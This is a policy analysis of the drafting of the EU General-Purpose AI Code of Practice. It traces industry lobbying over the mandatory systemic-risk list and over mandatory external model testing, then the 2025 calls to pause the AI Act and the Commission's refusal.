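Microsoft had a stronger case when it complained that the category was unclear. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* had already given large-scale manipulation as an example of an entry that left providers wide room for subjective judgement. In the third draft, the chairs tried to be more precise. They wrote, as a guide, that the risk exists unless a provider can rule out, "without reasonable doubt", that a system built on its model could use the techniques banned by Article 5, whatever the system's builder intended. But it is hard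 to see how the provider of any capable language model could rule that out.

In the final Code, the chairs kept manipulation on the mandatory list but deleted this guide. They now defined the risk by what the model makes possible instead of by reference to the ban on certain products. Microsoft therefore lost on the main point but got rid of the passage that most clearly confused the model with the systems built on it. The chairs did not explain the change, and other participants may have asked for it too.

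The new definition did not settle how to assess manipulation. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that the topic came up again at the third meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, where the Commission discusses the Code with companies that signed it.

### How discrimination left the mandatory list

Google and Microsoft had more success on discrimination, a risk both wanted off the mandatory list. The identical passage in their papers for member states was about this risk. The shared wording suggests that they coordinated or copied from the same source, such as a trade association's draft, but it does not show that the papers changed the chairs' minds.

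In the third draft, the chairs gave two reasons for the shorter list. They wanted to focus on risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of GPAI models. They also considered some of the omitted risks serious but "better addressed" by the Act's own chapters on AI systems and by the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. They did not claim that the evidence for discrimination was weak or that providers could not test for it.

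The first reason has a basis in the Act, whose definition of systemic risk also requires that the risk depend on advanced capabilities. A small, old model or a simple formula with no AI in it can discriminate against job applicants. If discrimination doesn't depend on advanced capabilities, it arguably falls outside the definition, however serious it is.

But the definition also covers harm to fundamental rights and risks that are significant because of a model's reach. In the second draft, the chairs had relied on reach, warning that a model could transfer illegal discriminatory patterns "to many downstream systems", meaning the products that other companies build on it. A biased model behind hundreds of hiring tools could affect millions of people in the same way, rather than only one employer's applicants. Recital 110 of the Act also gives discrimination as an example of a systemic risk,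 so legislators evidently did not think the definition excluded it.

Suppose a company finds that its new model ranks women's CVs below equally good CVs from men. Under the second draft, it would have had to include large-scale discrimination in its assessment even without this finding. Under the third, it would have had to do so only if it could reasonably foresee a systemic risk of discrimination and that risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. If its older, weaker models had the same bias, the company could conclude that the risk was not specific to those capabilities.

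The chairs' second reason depends on the other laws working. The Act's high-risk chapter is the most obvious place to deal with biased hiring, but the digital omnibus later postponed its duties. The chairs could not have known this in March 2025, but they had left discrimination partly to rules that would start later than planned.

### Complaints that fundamental rights had become optional

In a March 2025 letter, members of the European Parliament objected that the third draft had made it optional to consider risks to fundamental rights. Parliament had negotiated the Act, including the definition that mentions these rights, so its members had an institutional reason to object if experts appointed by the Commission narrowed the law through a voluntary document.

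CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) made the legal argument in more detail. It criticised the removal of discrimination and privacy from the risks that signatories would have to consider. It objected especially to the condition that a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. CDT read this condition as excluding any threat to fundamental rights that did not come from a model's advantage over less advanced ones, however much harm it did. Loss of control stayed on the mandatory list, although CDT had earlier found the evidence for that risk unclear.

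In a joint letter that CDT published in March, civil society groups said they expected external evaluations to lose some of their value, because outside experts would look only at the risks that the provider had identified. European companies building on a model might also get less information, because its provider could argue that it had nothing to share about an optional risk it had not selected. The groups also worried that if standards bodies later used the Code as a model, they would find fundamental rights in it only as background information. The director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies AI's effects on society, also criticised the narrower range of risks.

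"Optional" was a fair description, though the draft was not entirely consistent. In the measure, the chairs wrote that signatories "shall" select other systemic risks that they could foresee and that met the capability condition. But in explaining the appendix, they referred to "additional risks that providers may choose to assess and mitigate in the future". They also required a provider to document its selection in its report to the AI Office, so the Office could at least have seen what the provider had left out. The provider would still have made the first decision, however, and would have had to pay for any extra assessment.

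### The wider search in the final Code

The chairs left discrimination off the mandatory list in July, but they made the search for other risks more demanding. A signatory must now list the risks its model could pose that might be systemic, examine their nature and sources, decide which are systemic, and add the four mandatory risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the search must cover every type of harm in the Act's definition, including harm to fundamental rights. The provider in the hiring example would have to consider fundamental rights at the start, but it could still conclude that its model's bias was not a systemic risk.

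The chairs also expanded the list of possible sources of systemic risk to include a capability that could cause "persistent and serious infringement" of fundamental rights and a model's disregard for those rights. Discriminatory bias was already on the list and stayed there. None of these entries makes discrimination a mandatory risk, but a company that ignored it would find it harder to defend its search for risks.

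The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the final Code requires developers to look for risks beyond the four it lists, including risks to fundamental rights (CSET, 2025). *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) focuses on the four and finds them largely limited to traditional AI safety concerns, with almost no reference to fundamental rights outside the entry on manipulation. Both descriptions are accurate. The value of the wider search will depend on whether the AI Office challenges companies that search and find no additional risks.

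The mandatory risks still get stricter treatment. For each, a provider must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one its model has not reached, and use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. For risks it finds through its own search, it can use other criteria if capability levels don't suit them. This is sensible for discrimination, which may not get worse as models become more capable, but it also gives providers more room to set their own standard.

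Industry had the opposite objection to the search. Bitkom, the main association of German digital companies, opposed open-ended searches for risks and complained that the Code created new legal uncertainty for European AI providers. The complaint is understandable, because a company can check whether it has assessed four named risks but can never be sure that it has thought of every other risk. But a closed list in the Code would not have removed the uncertainty, because the Act requires providers to assess possible systemic risks, and the chairs had warned in every draft that a gap in the Code would not release providers from that duty.

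Bitkom also praised the Code's safety rules for setting results for providers to achieve and leaving the choice of method open. It thought this flexibility better suited to a fast-moving technology.

### Does strength of evidence explain the final list?

The chairs dropped discrimination but kept loss of control in all four versions. Researchers had documented discrimination in automated systems for years, while the case for loss of control rested much more on experiments and on reasoning about future models. This suggests that the chairs did not rank risks by evidence of harm.

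The chairs may have been looking for evidence that a model has an ability that would make a harm possible, rather than evidence that the harm has already happened. Discrimination has strong evidence of past harm. Weapons and cyber offence are better suited to tests of ability, because a tester can check whether a model finds software vulnerabilities without waiting for an attack. This would explain part of the list but not the removal of discrimination, since testers can also give a model matched CVs and compare the results. The chairs had treated discrimination as assessable three months earlier.

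Their stated focus on advanced capabilities fits the outcome better. As models improve, they plausibly become more able to help with weapons, hack and evade human control. They probably also become more persuasive, which would explain why manipulation stayed despite Microsoft's request. The argument that other laws already cover a risk cannot explain the difference by itself, because it applied to both manipulation and discrimination.

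It is also possible that the chairs gave way on discrimination to get large companies to sign. Google and Microsoft wanted the change, and providers had better access to the drafters than the groups that opposed it. But the chairs seem to have believed in the capability rule. In a statement published with the final Code, they urged the Commission to make clear that the systemic risk duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". The text was finished by then, so they no longer needed to make concessions. They also mentioned "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" without identifying them, so it is unclear how much the companies' objections influenced them.

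## The dispute over mandatory outside testing

Article 55 does not specify who must test a model for the systemic risks a signatory has identified. The chairs wanted people outside the company to do some of the testing, both before and after a model's release. Large providers and their trade associations wanted outside testing to be voluntary. They gave several reasons. One of Microsoft's was that the science of evaluation was still too young, an argument that featured more directly here than in any other dispute over the Code.

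### What the chairs asked for

Under the chairs' first draft, signatories would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" for every model with systemic risk, for instance by the AI Office or suitable third parties. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* pointed out that the Act did not provide for such audits. Respondents on all sides then asked the chairs what would make an outside assessor adequate.

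The chairs narrowed the requirement for outside testing in the European Commission's second draft. A signatory would need an outside assessor for a particular risk unless it could show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market. It would also need one if it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself, for example because the test required sensitive national security information. A signatory that searched in good faith but found no qualified assessor could rely on its own tests, but would have to explain this in its report to the AI Office.

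Under the second draft, a company whose model found software vulnerabilities far better than any model on sale would have had to look for an outside assessor for cyber offence, however good its own security team was. A company whose model only matched an existing one could have done the testing itself if it had the expertise.

After release, providers of closed models would have had to open them to outside researchers under a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish researchers who follow agreed rules. The chairs' suggested targets were to give researchers access within 30 days of a formal request and to let them publish their findings after 60 days' notice to the company.

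The chairs also wanted all evaluators, inside or outside the company, to have enough time, engineering support and computing budget. Signatories would work towards giving more of them "grey- and white-box access". With black-box access, a tester can only send prompts to a model and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and white-box access adds the weights and internal calculations. The extra access matters because companies train models to refuse dangerous requests. If a model refuses every question about nerve agents, a tester with black-box access may not be able to tell whether it could answer them without that training.

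Getting a model to show its full abilities, called elicitation, takes skilled work. For the most serious risks, the second draft set a target of spending 75% as many engineering hours on elicitation as the company spent on its largest non-safety project. Microsoft objected that fixed percentages would lock in current methods when companies should be developing better ones. The chairs dropped all numerical targets from the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in March 2025.

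The third draft kept outside assessment before and after release, but readers disagreed about whether it had made the assessment stricter. The Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed changes that made it harder for providers to "self-exclude". Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy (cep), in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, found external audits "severely restricted". The cep is a different think tank from CEPS, which helped the AI Office with the drafting process. The institute and Küsters were probably comparing the text with different drafts. The institute compared it with the second draft, while Küsters wrote of a weakening since "earlier versions", and the first draft had covered every model.

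### Microsoft's argument from immature science

Providers had told the chairs in 2024 that outside assessment was not ready to be made mandatory. In their notes on the second draft, the chairs reported the objection that the "ecosystem remains nascent". Providers also feared that outside assessment would turn into a system of official approval before release.

Microsoft sent a version of this objection to the German economy ministry on 10 February 2025, in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*. It wrote that giving outside evaluators time, engineering support, compute and "non-restrictive" access on request went "far beyond the still-evolving norms". It described the norm as letting in selected assessors under strict guidelines. At this stage Microsoft based its objection on what companies usually did and made no claim about how well the tests worked. It also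 made the access sound more open than the draft proposed, since the chairs had asked for "secure and non-restrictive access", subject to rules of engagement and safeguards against misuse. For the period after release, Microsoft proposed alternatives such as external research and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws). The chairs had already encouraged bug bounties, but as an addition to access.

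Microsoft made a broader argument in its paper of 8 April, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*. The argument has three premises:

- "AI evaluation science and standards are nascent";
- few experts outside the companies can assess systemic risks at the level of the model;
- the field is still developing criteria for knowing whether an external test is valid.

Microsoft concluded that mandatory outside assessment would use up limited risk management resources "without clear value towards regulatory outcomes". It also thought a mandate would create legal uncertainty and exceed the scope of the Act.

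Microsoft asked the chairs to make outside assessment optional. The Code would encourage it before a model's release only if the model posed additional risks, the provider lacked the expertise to assess them, and the provider could find a qualified assessor. The second draft had required outside assessment if either of the first two conditions was met. Under Microsoft's wording, the Code would not have encouraged outside assessment of an unusually dangerous model if the provider had a strong internal team.

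Microsoft accepted that providers must evaluate their models but wanted to choose how, and it did not ask for a delay. Anyone who thought evaluation was too immature for any binding rule would have had to object to Article 55 itself, which requires evaluation.

### Does immature science favour internal testing?

A provider that tests its own model has to use the same immature methods. In the second draft, the chairs set one standard of rigour for all evaluations. Results had to be correct in the test setting, predict the model's behaviour elsewhere, and be reproducible. If nobody yet knows how to show that an outside test meets this standard, it is hard to see how a company could show that its own test does.

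The immaturity of testing methods may even strengthen the case for outside testing. When methods are settled, a regulator can check a company's result by checking whether the company followed them. Without settled methods, more depends on the judgement of the people who choose the prompts, decide when to stop testing and interpret the answers. Testers who work for a company that is about to release the model have a reason to stop early.

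Microsoft's engineers know their model better than outside testers and have full access to it, so in many tests they would probably get more out of imperfect methods than outsiders with a few weeks and restricted access. That is a reason to give outsiders better access, but Microsoft also asked the chairs to put less emphasis on access. It suggested letting external experts contribute to tests that the company runs itself, which would bring in some outside knowledge but leave the company in control of the result.

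The shortage of assessors is a better argument because it affects only outside testing. If every provider had to hire from a handful of qualified organisations, some would wait a long time and others would settle for weak assessors. But the chairs had already dealt with this in December by excusing a signatory that searched and found nobody. A shortage justifies that exception, but not letting a company decline a qualified, available assessor.

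Mandatory outside testing could also help end the shortage of assessors, since few people will build an evaluation business if every potential client is free to turn them away. The chairs came close to this argument in the third draft. They listed "support and growth of the ecosystem" for trustworthy AI among their drafting principles, and wanted to encourage third parties to help collect evidence. This effect is still only a prediction, though, and a duty would offer little help to companies that need an assessor soon.

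The chairs replied to the providers in December 2024. They did not dispute that the ecosystem was young, but treated this as a reason to define when outside assessment was needed and to allow exceptions. They responded to the fear of official approval by pointing out that a provider had to hand over the assessor's findings only when it released the model, and that it could disagree with them as long as it said so in its report.

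Küsters was more concerned about competition, arguing in the cep analysis that loopholes in external auditing favour dominant companies, which can more easily audit themselves. Under the second draft, for example, a small provider without in-house experts would have had to look for outside testers, while a large provider could have tested an identical model with its own staff. Making all outside testing optional would have removed this duty, but the small provider would still have had to evaluate its model and might have had to pay outsiders anyway.

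### Reasons that did not depend on the science

Microsoft also made a legal argument that did not depend on how mature the science of evaluation was. It read Recital 114 of the Act as allowing providers to choose internal or external testing "as appropriate". The Act's history gives this reading some support, because negotiators discussed independent auditors in 2023 but Article 55 does not mention them.

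The chairs thought the same recital let them specify when outside testing was appropriate. Their reading is plausible, since a code that repeated "as appropriate" without explaining it would give companies little guidance. A provider that rejected the rule could also decline to sign the safety and security chapter.

In a passage about copyright in its February paper, Microsoft had warned against treating recitals as a source of obligations. This is consistent with its April argument, because a recital can help interpret a duty without creating a new one, but it means that Recital 114 could not settle the matter alone.

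Google gave different reasons in its February paper for the finance ministry, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*. The paper has no named author, but Lobbyregister shows that Google Germany filed it under the number SG2503310326. Google wrote that mandatory third-party assessments contradicted the Act's risk-based approach, could expose "sensitive IP" and would create bottlenecks. It accused the drafters more generally of reviving "ideas that were debated and rejected during the legislative process". It did not mention immature methods. It added that "independent testing should be preferred", without explaining how this would differ from third-party testing.

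The worry about intellectual property is reasonable. An outsider with white-box access could learn how a company builds its models, and anyone who stole the weights would have the model itself. The usual remedies are confidentiality agreements and secure facilities, which a company would need however good the tests were. Bottlenecks result partly from the shortage of assessors that Microsoft described. But outside testing would slow a release even with plenty of assessors and excellent methods, because a careful evaluation takes weeks.

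Trade associations mostly argued that outside testing would be costly and that the Act did not require it. In *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code*, Kroet reports that Boniface de Champris of the technology lobby group CCIA complained of "burdensome external risk assessments" in the code's third draft. Elias Papadopoulos of DOT Europe, which represents internet companies, said that third-party assessment was "not an obligation in the AI Act itself".

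Both associations joined eight others in a May 2025 statement, EuroISPA's *Putting Simplification into Action*. The ten associations listed the "mandatory involvement of third parties in risk assessments" among requirements they considered needlessly complex, burdensome and beyond the scope of the Act. They said the Code could be valuable because relevant standards were "lacking or only beginning to emerge" and it would help companies comply in the meantime. Microsoft, a member of BSA, which signed the statement, had used the lack of standards as a reason to make part of the Code optional.

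### Microsoft's request for capability tests

In June 2025 Microsoft seemed more confident in evaluation. The Commission was preparing its guidelines on the GPAI rules and had asked whether training compute was the best available measure of a model's generality and capabilities. In *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, sent to the German economy ministry on 23 June, Microsoft called capability evaluations "the best metric" and said it wanted them as an optional alternative to the compute threshold. It wrote that growing investment in standardised tools was making evaluations more reliable than indirect measures.

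This does not flatly contradict the April paper. Microsoft again acknowledged that methods were unsettled, warning that companies could not yet rely fully on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) because models soon reach the top scores, new benchmarks keep replacing old ones and there is no standard approach. The April paper also concerned a different kind of test, the assessment of systemic risk. Finding out whether a model could help someone build a weapon is harder than comparing two models' scores in mathematics or programming, so a company can consistently trust such comparisons more than tests for systemic risk.

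Under both requests, the provider would decide when to use the evidence from testing. It could use capability tests to argue that its model should be exempt from the systemic risk duties, and decline outside tests that might show the model to be dangerous. If the methods are too uncertain to justify a duty, they are also a weak basis for an exemption, since a misleading score could leave a dangerous model without any of the heavier safeguards.

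Microsoft went further on models made by modifying an existing one. In the third draft, the chairs had proposed lighter treatment for such a model if, among other conditions, it scored no higher than the original on state-of-the-art benchmarks of general capability. Microsoft wanted this condition to cover only "a majority of relevant categories" instead of every benchmark, and suggested six categories. A modified model could then have met the condition even if it was better than the original at software engineering and at acting autonomously, both relevant to hacking, as long as it was no better in the other four. It would still have had to meet the other conditions, including that the changes added no new features relevant to systemic risk.

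Microsoft supported using compute for the time being, though it called compute imperfect and noted that there was no standard method for measuring it either. It accepted that a rough measure could give companies legal certainty while better ones developed. Microsoft therefore did not believe that immature measurement always rules out a binding rule. This weakens its April argument, which needed a further reason for outside testing in particular to wait for better science.

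Microsoft also asked the Commission to raise the threshold for systemic risk from 10^25 to 10^26 operations, preferably before August. This would have put the 300-billion-parameter model in the earlier example below the threshold. Microsoft now also wanted signatories to have a grace period beyond 2 August 2025 to carry out the Code. It argued that the Code's delay had used up the three months companies were supposed to have between the Code and the start of their duties. It did not base this request on the state of evaluation science.

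### The rule in the final Code

The European Commission's final Code still required outside testing, with two exceptions. Besides testing their models themselves, "Signatories will ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" for each systemic risk.

The first is for a "similarly safe or safer model". The provider has to compare its model with a reference model that was on the market before the Code came out or has since been through the full risk assessment. The provider must not expect the new model to cause harm in any way materially different from the reference model. The new model must also score no higher on benchmarks of general capability and of abilities relevant to the risk, except for minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. A flagship model that clearly outperforms everything before it would fail this comparison for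 every risk. The provider must also know the reference model well. The Code assumes this for the provider's own models, but a provider would seldom have enough information about a competitor's closed model to use it.

The second exception is for signatories that "fail to appoint" qualified evaluators despite searching early and promptly notifying those they identify. One example the Code gives of such a search is a public call lasting 20 business days. The signatory must then account for the extra uncertainty from having no outside evaluation when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The chairs thus accepted Microsoft's point that assessors were scarce, but treated missing outside tests as a reason for more caution.

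Under the Code, evaluators should also get adequate compute, staff and engineering support, and at least 20 business days for testing is appropriate for most risks and methods. A public call followed by testing could therefore take about eight weeks, but a provider can run the call while it is still training the model.

After release, signatories must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safety measures. They must also share any written reasoning the model produces. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. This duty, too, does not apply to similarly safe models.

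The table compares the final text with what Microsoft had requested in April.

| Microsoft's request | Final Code |
|---|---|
| Outside testing before release should be optional | Required, with two exceptions |
| Outside testing after release should be optional | Access required unless the model is similarly safe, but providers publish their own criteria for selecting evaluators |
| Less emphasis on grey- and white-box access | Access to a model's internals only "as appropriate" |
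| Less emphasis on specific resources | Adequate time, information and compute still required |
| Qualifications for evaluators should be flexible | A PhD is only one of several "indicative" qualifications, but outside evaluators need significant expertise and experience |

Microsoft lost on its main demand and gained some flexibility in the details, though others may have asked for the same changes. The chairs used Microsoft's word "nascent" in the qualification requirement, which can be met with three years' work in a relevant field, or equivalent experience "if that field is nascent".

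The first exception may matter more than the second. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes it as covering a model "already proven comparably safe". But the provider makes the comparison itself, using what the Code calls "light-weight benchmarks", and no outsider has to confirm the result before release. The provider must leave a wide enough margin for measurement errors, and the AI Office can question its reasoning later. Still, if evaluation science is as immature as Microsoft wrote, a company could wrongly conclude from its own tests that it does not need outside testing.

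Industry's reactions suggest that outside testing was not a decisive obstacle. In May, BSA said mandatory third-party involvement went beyond the scope of the Act, yet in July it praised the final text for "better alignment with the scope of the AI Act", although the text still contained the requirement. Bitkom's *EU Anforderungen KI Anbieter* (2025) criticised very extensive but vague testing duties, without singling out external evaluators. Microsoft had committed to signing the code by the end of July, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. So had Google, although it still complained of "steps that slow approvals", Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice* reported.

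## The "stop the clock" letters and the Commission's refusal

Until the spring of 2025, companies mostly tried to change what the Code would require. In June, with the Code late and the GPAI duties set to begin on 2 August, more of them asked for a delay instead. A delay would help a company whatever the final text said, and companies with no stake in the Code could support one too. By early July, trade associations, start-up founders, several governments and the heads of some of Europe's largest companies had called for a pause. The Commission refused, and the GPAI duties began on time.

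### The first calls for a pause

The US government had reportedly pushed for a pause in April. The idea reached EU ministers on 2 June in a paper on simplifying digital law, the Council of the European Union's *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (2025). Poland, which was then chairing the ministers' meetings, had written the paper. In one line of a long table of ideas, Poland suggested reusing "stop the clock", a mechanism the EU had already applied to its sustainability rules for companies. Legislators would postpone the date a law applies if "compliance tools like standards" were not available. Poland gave the AI Act as one of two examples.

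They presented this as one of the ideas stakeholders had raised most often. In April they had held a roundtable with Commission officials and thirteen industry associations, including BusinessEurope, DOT Europe and the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU, and had also collected written contributions. They did not record who suggested the pause, but given the guest list it probably came from industry.

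Ministers discussed the paper on 6 June. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told them that if standards and guidelines were late, "we should not rule out postponing some parts of the AI Act", according to Andrews in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*. She also complained that talk of delay had created uncertainty and made companies less willing to engage. A Czech deputy minister wanted a two-year delay for everything not yet in force. Spain's digital minister opposed stopping the clock and spoke instead of "synchronizing our clocks".

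Virkkunen did not specify which parts she had in mind. A few days later, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready* that the Commission's internal discussions had so far covered only the high-risk rules. Poland's deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, told him that a pause for the GPAI rules should also be an option if the Code was not ready. Standerski admitted that the duties would begin in August, while the Commission would not propose amendments until the last quarter of the year. As a stopgap, he suggested an informal agreement that the Commission would not sue member states for failing to apply the law. This might have helped with rules that national authorities enforce, but it would have done little for GPAI providers, because the Commission supervises them itself.

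Trade associations went further than Virkkunen. CCIA, whose members include Apple, Meta and Google's parent company, told the Commission on 5 June that companies needed more time. On 26 June, as EU leaders met in Brussels, CCIA Europe urged them to postpone the Act "until all missing elements are in place". It proposed no end date, so the pause would have lasted until the Commission and the standards bodies finished their work.

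The US Chamber of Commerce had backed the Polish idea on the day of the ministers' meeting. Helzer and Torres (2025), writing for the Chamber, complained that the Code was late and that the Act burdened GPAI developers most, the majority of them American. But the cost estimate they cited, €300,000 to €400,000 at the start, was for a small firm developing a high-risk system, so it doesn't show what a GPAI provider would pay.

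Companies also cited late or unclear guidance as a reason to postpone other digital laws, so the argument evidently did not depend on anything peculiar to AI. Roccia's *A view from Brussels* notes that DigitalEurope, another trade association, wanted a one-year delay to the Data Act, the EU's law on data sharing, because its rules were also unclear.

In late June, Swedish Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson became the first head of government to call for a pause, according to Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure* (2025). He told the Swedish parliament that it was confusing for the Act to come into force "without there being common standards", Biometric Update's *Should the EU put a pause on rolling out the AI Act?* reported. This was a fair complaint about the high-risk rules, which rely on harmonised standards, but less apt for the GPAI rules,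 because the Act provided for a code to stand in for standards until they existed. In July, Kristersson wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen asking for a grace period for the Act, among other things, according to MLex's *Sweden has wishlist for EU digital, AI laws simplification package* (2025).

Kristersson's stand inspired Johannes Schildt, the founder of the Swedish health company Kry, to draft an open letter. It appeared on 30 June in Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025). Its nearly 30 supporters included senior figures from Lovable, which makes an AI programming tool, the AI video company Synthesia and the scooter-rental company Voi. The founders wanted a pause until the law was clear and cited the delays to the Code, according to MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (2025).

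Two people close to the letter explained their concerns to Sifted. Julia Elf, who co-founded Schildt's new company, thought large firms could afford compliance departments but start-ups could not. Synthesia's Alexandru Voica feared that each member state would enforce its own version of the rules. Neither concern was a strong reason to postpone the GPAI duties. A start-up that trains its own large model would have to meet them, but one that builds on another company's model stands to gain, since the model's provider must give it information. The Commission alone supervises GPAI models, so the member states could not have enforced 27 versions of those duties.

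### The letter of 3 July

Three days after the founders' letter, a group of European chief executives and association heads published one to von der Leyen and three other members of the Commission. The EU AI Champions Initiative organised it and has the full text on its website. The signatories asked the Commission to propose postponing the Act's main remaining duties by two years (a "clock-stop"), covering both the high-risk duties due in August 2026 and the GPAI duties due 30 days after the letter.

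Most of their reasons applied to both. They complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations", which they thought would hold back European AI developers and ordinary companies that wanted to use AI. They also pointed out that guidelines and standards were still unfinished. Their only reason specific to GPAI models was that the Code had not come out. It was about to, although a company that had waited for it would still have little time to act on it.

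The signatories wanted the two years both for preparation and for "further simplification of the new rules", covering GPAI models as well as high-risk systems. Stopping the clock usually changes a law's dates but not its content, so this request went further. It also fit poorly with their complaint about uncertainty, because a provider would have spent the pause not knowing which of its duties would survive. The signatories could reply that waiting costs a company less than building a compliance system and then rebuilding it. That is a reasonable argument for a company that has not started, but a pause would penalise any company that had already prepared for August.

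The signatories did not mention systemic risk or model evaluation in the letter. They asked the Commission to put "regulatory quality over speed", but their examples of poor quality were overlapping rules and missing guidance. They did not claim that researchers knew too little about the dangers of AI, or that tests for them were unreliable. Microsoft had made that kind of argument to the German economy ministry three months earlier, when it asked for outside testing to be optional. An open letter has less room for technical detail than a ministry paper, and the signatories wrote that they had "detailed proposals", which they did not include. But they could easily have added a sentence on immature testing if they had thought it an important reason for delay.

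### Who organised it and who signed

The EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of companies led by the investment firm General Catalyst, launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 to promote the development and use of AI in European industry. Jeannette zu Fürstenberg signed the letter on its behalf. She had helped start the executives' letter of June 2023 with the chairman of Airbus and an adviser to Mistral. The chief executives of Airbus and Mistral both signed the 2025 letter.

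Few of the other signatories developed GPAI models, though Black Forest Labs, a German company that makes image generators, did. The rest included Mercedes-Benz, Lufthansa, BNP Paribas, the chipmaking equipment manufacturer ASML, the supermarket chain Carrefour and the puzzle maker Ravensburger. Such companies mostly use AI or build it into products, so the high-risk rules were likely to matter more to them than the GPAI rules.

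Mirakl, a French e-commerce software company, was one of the few signatories to explain why it signed. Its vice-president Hugo Weber said it was comfortable with "90% of the AI Act", according to Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025). His two complaints were about AI systems. He wanted a clearer line between a system's provider and a company that merely deploys it, and he objected to differing national interpretations. His one worry about models was that OpenAI and other US developers might withdraw from the EU if it regulated too much, leaving European companies with worse AI than their competitors. A customer of GPAI providers could therefore have a reason to support a pause in those providers' duties, but only if the developers would actually withdraw.

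Reports of how many people signed differ:

| Source | Number given |
|---|---|
| Kroet (2025), in *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* | More than 40 European companies |
| SiliconANGLE's *Europe’s biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU’s landmark AI Act* (2025), citing the Financial Times | 44 companies |
| Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP* | 46 chief executives |
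| Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) | 50 business leaders |
| The initiative's own website | 58 names |

Some people probably signed after the first reports. The totals also depend on who is counted, because six of the 58 names represent associations or the initiative itself, leaving 52 companies. The coalition has a larger group of supporters, with more than 110 organisations on its website and over 120 according to Silicon Canals, but they did not necessarily all support the letter.

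Kroet listed Siemens among the signatories, but the published list has only Siemens Energy, a separate company. Techzine reported that Siemens' chief executive, Roland Busch, refused to sign because he thought the letter did not go far enough.

### What the pause would have meant for a new model

Under the original Act, if a company released a new model in September 2025, trained with more than 10^25 operations, the duties applied from the day of release. From 2 August 2026, the Commission could fine the company for failing to meet them.

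The signatories asked for a two-year delay but did not say which of the GPAI dates should move. The choice mattered because the Act gave providers two more years to comply for models already on the market when the duties began. If legislators had moved only the start of the duties, the company would have had to comply from August 2027. If they had moved every GPAI date by two years, the September model would have counted as an older model, because it came out before the new start date, and the deadline for older models would have moved from August 2027 to August 2029.

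| | Original Act | Only the start of the duties moves | Every GPAI date moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company must comply for this model from | Release in September 2025 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2029 |
| Commission can fine it for breaches from | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2029 |

A two-year pause could therefore have exempted this model for almost four years. Even under the milder version, the company could have sold it for about 23 months without notifying the Commission, assessing its systemic risks or reporting serious incidents. AI companies often replace their leading models within a year, so most of its users might well have moved to its successors before any duty applied.

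The company might still have tested the model, since large developers commonly had their own safety frameworks, but it could have decided for itself what to test and whom to tell. A pause would have deprived the AI Office of a good deal of information while it was supposed to be learning how to supervise these models.

The signatories had also left Parliament and the Council only a month to pass a law that would stop the GPAI duties from starting. Any change to the dates had to go through the legislative process, as Kai Zenner, head of staff to the German MEP Axel Voss, had told Andrews in June. A law passed after the duties started would have suspended rules that companies were already supposed to be following.

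### The Commission's refusal

The Commission answered the next day. "There is no grace period. There is no pause," its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told a press conference, according to Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025). He explained, "We have legal deadlines established in a legal text."

The Commission cannot suspend a law that Parliament and the Council have passed, but it can propose an amendment, as the signatories had asked. It was already preparing a package of changes to EU digital law. Pinsent Masons, citing an interview Virkkunen gave to Politico, reported that she planned to decide by the end of August whether to postpone the high-risk rules, depending on whether the standards were ready. Regnier's refusal therefore ruled out a delay to the GPAI duties but left the later high-risk deadlines open to change.

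Even for GPAI models, the Commission was willing to be flexible about the Code. Regnier told Kroet that it was discussing the end of 2025 as a date for companies to implement the Code, well before enforcement would begin. On the day of the refusal, he confirmed that the idea was still under consideration, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Because the Code was voluntary, the Commission could give signatories time to implement it without amending the Act.

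Not all members of Parliament opposed a delay. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP, told an IAPP event that "a delay is acceptable" but that a long one could deprive the law of the momentum it needed. Zenner complained that his boss and others had warned during the original negotiations that the deadlines were too short. He still wanted regulators to carry on, because he thought the worst outcome would be for the EU to seem to abandon its plans at the first sign of opposition.

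### The reply from civil society

On 9 July, 43 organisations and nine experts published a reply, EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). EDRi is a network of digital rights groups. The other signatories included Amnesty International, the European consumer organisation BEUC and Corporate Europe Observatory. The Commission had already refused a delay, but the signatories were worried about its plans for simplification later in the year.

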